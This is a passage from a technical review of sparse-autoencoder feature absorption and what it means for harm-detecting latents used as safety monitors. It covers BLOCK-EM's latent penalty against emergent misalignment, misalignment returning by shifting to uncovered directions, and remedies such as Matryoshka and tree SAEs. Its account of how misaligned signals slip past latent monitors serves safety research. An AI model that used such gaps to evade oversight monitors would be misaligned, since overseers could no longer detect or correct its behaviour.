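The edits so far act while the model runs. Developers can also make a lasting change by training a model to keep a latent quiet. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 20 latents in layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment when steered. During fine-tuning on bad advice, they penalised any change in these latents that went beyond the original model's level in the direction associated with misalignment. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is:

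max(0, z_new − z_original)²

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40 per cent of unrelated test prompts. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21 per cent, and a very strong one lowered it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Using the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad advice. At one setting, it fell by 93 per cent on average across six domains, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points.

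With longer training, misalignment came back. This happened even when the researchers froze all layers after the penalised one, so it did not require changes to later layers. When they replaced the trained model's layer 20 activations with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared. They also found new latents in that layer that could steer the behaviour. They conclude that training had probably moved the signal to directions that their 20 latents did not cover.

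This does not show that absorption caused the return, because the model could have used directions unrelated to it. The toy model does suggest that absorbed cases would escape this kind of training from the start, though this is an inference that Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test. Suppose fine-tuning adds harm to an activation that was originally 0, and the penalty covers only the absorbed harm latent:

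| New activation | Harm latent's strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ (arson) | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ (poisoning, fully absorbed) | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ (poisoning, latent fires at 0.22) | 0.22 | about 0.05 |

The model would get a strong signal against arson but none against poisoning where the latent is fully absorbed. Squaring worsens the effect of partial absorption, since a latent at 22 per cent of its proper strength produces only 5 per cent of the proper penalty.

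The penalty could even push the model's activations into the gap. The absorbed latent's encoder computes f₁ − f₂, so training can lower the latent's activation on an arson text either by reducing the harm feature or by adding the poisoning feature. Whether a real model would add the poisoning feature depends on how that affects the rest of its training loss. A developer could check for this by measuring whether the specific latents strengthen as the general one weakens.

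Penalising a rise in x · d₁ instead of the latent's strength would remove this loophole in the toy model, because arson and poisoning would then incur the same penalty. It would not stop a model from using other directions, as the model in *BLOCK-EM* apparently did. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long training with the newly found latents added to the penalty, misalignment stayed consistently lower.

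## Training methods that reduce absorption, and what they cost

Making an SAE narrower or less sparse reduces absorption but can make its harm latent worse in other ways. Chanin and colleagues conclude that narrowing an SAE only replaces absorption with hedging. Raising L0 adds false alarms, as it did in the spelling experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that no single L0 was best on all their tests, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

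Neither change removes the cause of absorption, which is that the training loss is lower when one latent writes both harm and poisoning than when two latents write one each. Other remedies change the loss or the architecture so that silencing the harm latent no longer lowers the loss.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

The simplest remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses the same set for both detecting and writing. In the toy data with four features, an SAE with tied weights recovered the parent and the child exactly, whereas an ordinary SAE had absorbed the parent. Tying also worked with ten features packed into nine dimensions, where any two directions had a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero.

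Overlap probably explains the error, because a tied latent can't subtract overlapping directions without also writing the subtraction into the reconstruction. These experiments did not include a language model, which has far more overlapping features than the toy data.

Tied weights don't prevent hedging either, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

### Matryoshka SAEs

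The best-tested remedy comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in a fixed order and must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first *m* latents each time:

loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖² + auxiliary term

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the auxiliary term helps revive latents that have stopped firing. In the main experiment, *m* was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs only once, so a latent that is inactive in one reconstruction is inactive in all of them.

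Suppose the harm latent belongs to the first group and the poisoning latent to a later one. If the harm latent stays silent on a poisoning text, the first reconstruction loses the harm direction, because the poisoning latent isn't available to supply it. The two-latent model from the proof shows how much this matters. On a poisoning text, the first reconstruction has an error of 1 + δ², where δ is again the degree of absorption. With an L1 penalty charged at both levels, the part of the loss that depends on δ is:

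δ² − 2λδ

This is lowest when δ = λ. If λ is 0.1, the harm latent fires at 0.9 on poisoning texts. Without the inner reconstruction, the minimum in the same model is at δ = 1, where the latent does not fire on these texts.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the expected difference on toy data. Parents' latents stopped firing when a child was present in the ordinary SAE but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. An example from a small model trained on children's stories is closer to the case of harm features because it involves meaning. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding female latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent for female names with no such gaps.

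The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.49 for a batch TopK SAE. Both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for the batch TopK SAE, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on four of their seven other tests, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often had no advantage above 200. The best single latents for detecting labelled concepts came from wide L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200, although the scores on that test were close. An SAE with little absorption therefore won't necessarily contain the best single-latent detector.

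### Hedging in the inner levels

The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. A harm latent in that group may include part of any related concept whose own latent is in a later group.

Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues gave each reconstruction its own weight β to let the two effects cancel. Their toy data had one parent and three children, and the inner level contained a single latent. An inner weight of 0 produced absorption, and a very large one produced hedging. At 0.25, the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

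They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, giving each level a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, these SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three kinds of test: detecting concepts with few latents, avoiding feature splitting, and removing one concept without disturbing others. Absorption also remained low. Larger fractions did better on a related test, which removes a misleading association from a classifier, but the researchers could not explain why.

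The weights add another setting to tune, and one weight per level can't balance every parent with its children. A value that suits a harm latent may be wrong for another latent at the same level whose children are more common. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a separate weight for each latent might help, but did not test this.

### Freezing a core of useful latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds a set of latents, called the core, that takes part in every reconstruction. It finds them by repeated training:

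1. Train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in the smallest reconstruction affects the model's prediction of the next token.
2. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total estimated effect.
3. Copy only the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

The method ran for seven cycles and selected 197 latents in both of the last two. New SAEs built around these latents did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, particularly absorption.

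The method could reduce absorption in two ways. First, a frozen encoder direction can't learn to subtract a new child, although its threshold can still change. Second, core latents don't count towards the sparsity limit in the main version, so silencing them doesn't help meet it. This also makes the main comparison uneven, because the new SAEs can have more active latents than the baselines. A version that counted core latents towards the limit showed similar trends.

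Finding the core requires several full training runs, and automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The selection rule may also exclude a harm latent, because it ranks latents by a high percentile of their effect across tokens. At the 99th percentile, the paper's example, a latent that fires on fewer than one token in a hundred scores zero, and a harm latent could easily be that rare in ordinary web text. If a harm latent entered the core with a gap in its encoder, freezing would preserve the gap.

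### Keeping decoder columns apart

In the toy model, the decoder columns of the harm and poisoning latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with full absorption and 0 without it. A penalty on similar columns therefore discourages absorption. OrtSAE, a 2025 design by Korznikov and colleagues, penalises the similarity between each latent's column and its nearest neighbour.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add the latents' activity to this idea. For each latent *i*, their method finds the latent *j* with the most similar column and charges:

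ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two columns, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ lists the strengths of latent *i* across a batch of inputs, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take a batch of 100 texts, of which 5 are about poisoning and 20 are harmful in other ways, with all columns held at length 1:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all strengths (L1 cost) | 30 | 27.1 |
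| ‖Z‖ for harm plus ‖Z‖ for poisoning | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| ρ² | 0 | 0.5 |
| *C²R* charge | 0 | 3.8 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the new penalty opposes it. The ‖Z‖ terms alone would still allow slight absorption, because in this example their sum falls until the poisoning latent carries a third of the harm direction. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorbed pairs in trained SAEs and found that 88 per cent were past the point where the corresponding sum starts to rise.

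They also compared four designs on first letters in Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, and the figures are averages over five training runs. The last column measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, where 1 is perfect.

| Design | Absorption | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
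| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| *C²R* | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues present their method as the best of those that preserve reconstruction. But Matryoshka SAEs had about half as much absorption, and their loss in the last column was small. The difference between OrtSAE and *C²R* was within the variation between training runs.

The penalty needs careful tuning, because reconstruction began to worsen when the researchers doubled the weight they had chosen. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours reduced absorption further but badly damaged reconstruction. The researchers also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions naturally overlap. This could be a problem for harm features. Fraud and deception, for example, probably share part of their meaning in the model, and forcing their directions apart could make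 both features less accurate.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between all pairs of decoder columns to make edits more isolated. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder. In the toy model, that penalty would not discourage absorption, because the dot product of the harm latent's encoder, f₁ − δf₂, and the poisoning latent's decoder, f₂ + δf₁, is zero for every δ. The reverse pair also gives zero. A penalty has to compare decoders with each other to detect this pattern.

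### Building a hierarchy into the SAE

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when the parent fires. If the harm latent is the parent of the poisoning latent, turning off the harm latent also turns off the poisoning latent, and the reconstruction loses both directions.

*Tree SAE* moves latents within its tree during training, so no one has to know in advance which concepts belong under which. When a latent has been inactive for more than ten million tokens, the method assigns it to a parent whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. The developer chooses only the number of levels and their sizes.

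On GPT-2 small, absorption was close to the level in Matryoshka SAEs and well below the level in TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was better than in either. The main drawback was that many latents never fired. The tree also contained some false parent-child groups. One parent latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning", but the method that earlier work used to find children assigned it a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired weakly on those two words.

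The tree requires only that the parent's strength be above zero, so a harm latent could satisfy the rule by firing at 0.01 on every poisoning text. A monitor with a normal threshold would still miss those texts. Each latent in a tree also has only one parent, although poisoning could belong under both harm and chemistry. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes SAEs that learn more flexible graphs.

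A hierarchical design does not always reduce absorption. The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not. It recovered a hierarchy in toy data, but in the *Tree SAE* comparison it had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, even though it had the best reconstruction of all the designs. The evidence for tied weights also comes from toy data, so this result is a reason to be cautious about them.

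### Giving a concept several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi question the assumption that each concept is a single direction. In Mistral 7B, the months of the year form a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. Suppose a concept has three dimensions and only one latent is allowed to fire for it. Halving the permitted error then roughly quadruples their lower bound on the number of latents.

SASA replaces single latents with groups. Each group can write in several directions, and the sparsity limit counts active groups instead of active directions. If one group covered harm and several specific kinds of harm, writing both harm and poisoning would count as one active group, the same as writing either alone, so training would no longer reward absorption within that group. A further penalty keeps groups from using more dimensions than they need.

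SASA had less absorption than standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets, it also had less absorption for families of related concepts, but its reconstruction was worse. The proofs concern feature splitting under an L1 penalty, so the evidence on absorption is experimental.

A group is harder to use as a harm monitor than a single latent, because a group that covers harm and poisoning may also fire on a chemistry exam question. To separate harmful text from the exam question, the developer would have to find the harm direction inside the group, which probably requires labelled examples.

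### Recovering a hierarchy from absorbed latents

A broad direction can also be estimated from the latents that absorbed it. If the latents for poisoning, arson and fraud have each absorbed harm, their decoder columns all contain the harm direction, and averaging the columns strengthens it relative to the parts specific to each. In the toy model, the average of three fully absorbing columns has a cosine of 0.87 with the harm direction, and the average of ten has a cosine of 0.95.

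Real absorption can be much weaker. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with its spelling direction. If each column had that cosine with the harm direction, the average of ten columns would have a cosine of 0.36 with it, and the average of a hundred would have 0.77. This assumes that the columns share nothing else. Latents for violent crimes may also share the style of news reports, and an average would preserve that too.

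Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that decoder columns preserve families of concepts. They randomly replaced the children in their WordNet families with children from other families 500 times, and none of these regroupings reproduced their main result. Adding a family's direction to the activations of Pythia-160m made the model favour the parent category, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But the direction of a single child worked equally well, so the experiment identified the family but could not separate the parent from its children.

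A shared direction doesn't prove absorption either, since a concept that has split completely into narrower latents also produces one. The method also needs a list of likely child latents, and the attempt to find absorbed pairs without labels failed. For harm, a developer could start with Weng and colleagues' catalogue of safety latents, average the columns of related latents, and test the result on labelled texts.

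### What spelling scores suggest about harm

None of the absorption scores above is for harm or ethics features. The closest test in Karvonen and colleagues' suite tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model. It finds latents that fire more on biology texts than on general ones, and sets them to negative values wherever they fire. Matryoshka SAEs were among the leaders on absorption but not on this test. But the test is a poor guide to harm, because it measures lost knowledge and had only one usable set of questions for Gemma 2 2B.

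The spelling results give some reason to expect less absorption of harm, because the methods change an incentive that doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. But the size of the improvement may be very different. Matryoshka SAEs protect a harm latent only if it comes in an earlier group than the latents that might absorb it. If a harm latent is at position 1,500 and a poisoning latent is at position 20,000 in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAE, the first three reconstructions include harm but not poisoning, so all three penalise absorption. If the harm latent is instead at position 16,000, every reconstruction includes both latents or neither, so the original reward for absorption remains.

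First letters are likely to reach the early groups because every word has one, and the early groups learn whatever most reduces error across the training text. Harm is much rarer in web text, and some specific forms of it, such as violent crime, may be nearly as common as the general concept. Adding more safety-related text might move harm into an earlier group, but it would also make specific harms more common and give them more latents of their own.

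A developer who uses a Matryoshka SAE can check whether the harm latent is in an earlier group than its likely absorbers. If they share a group, a low absorption score on spelling is weak evidence about absorption in that latent. If the harm latent comes first, the developer still has to measure its recall on each kind of harm.
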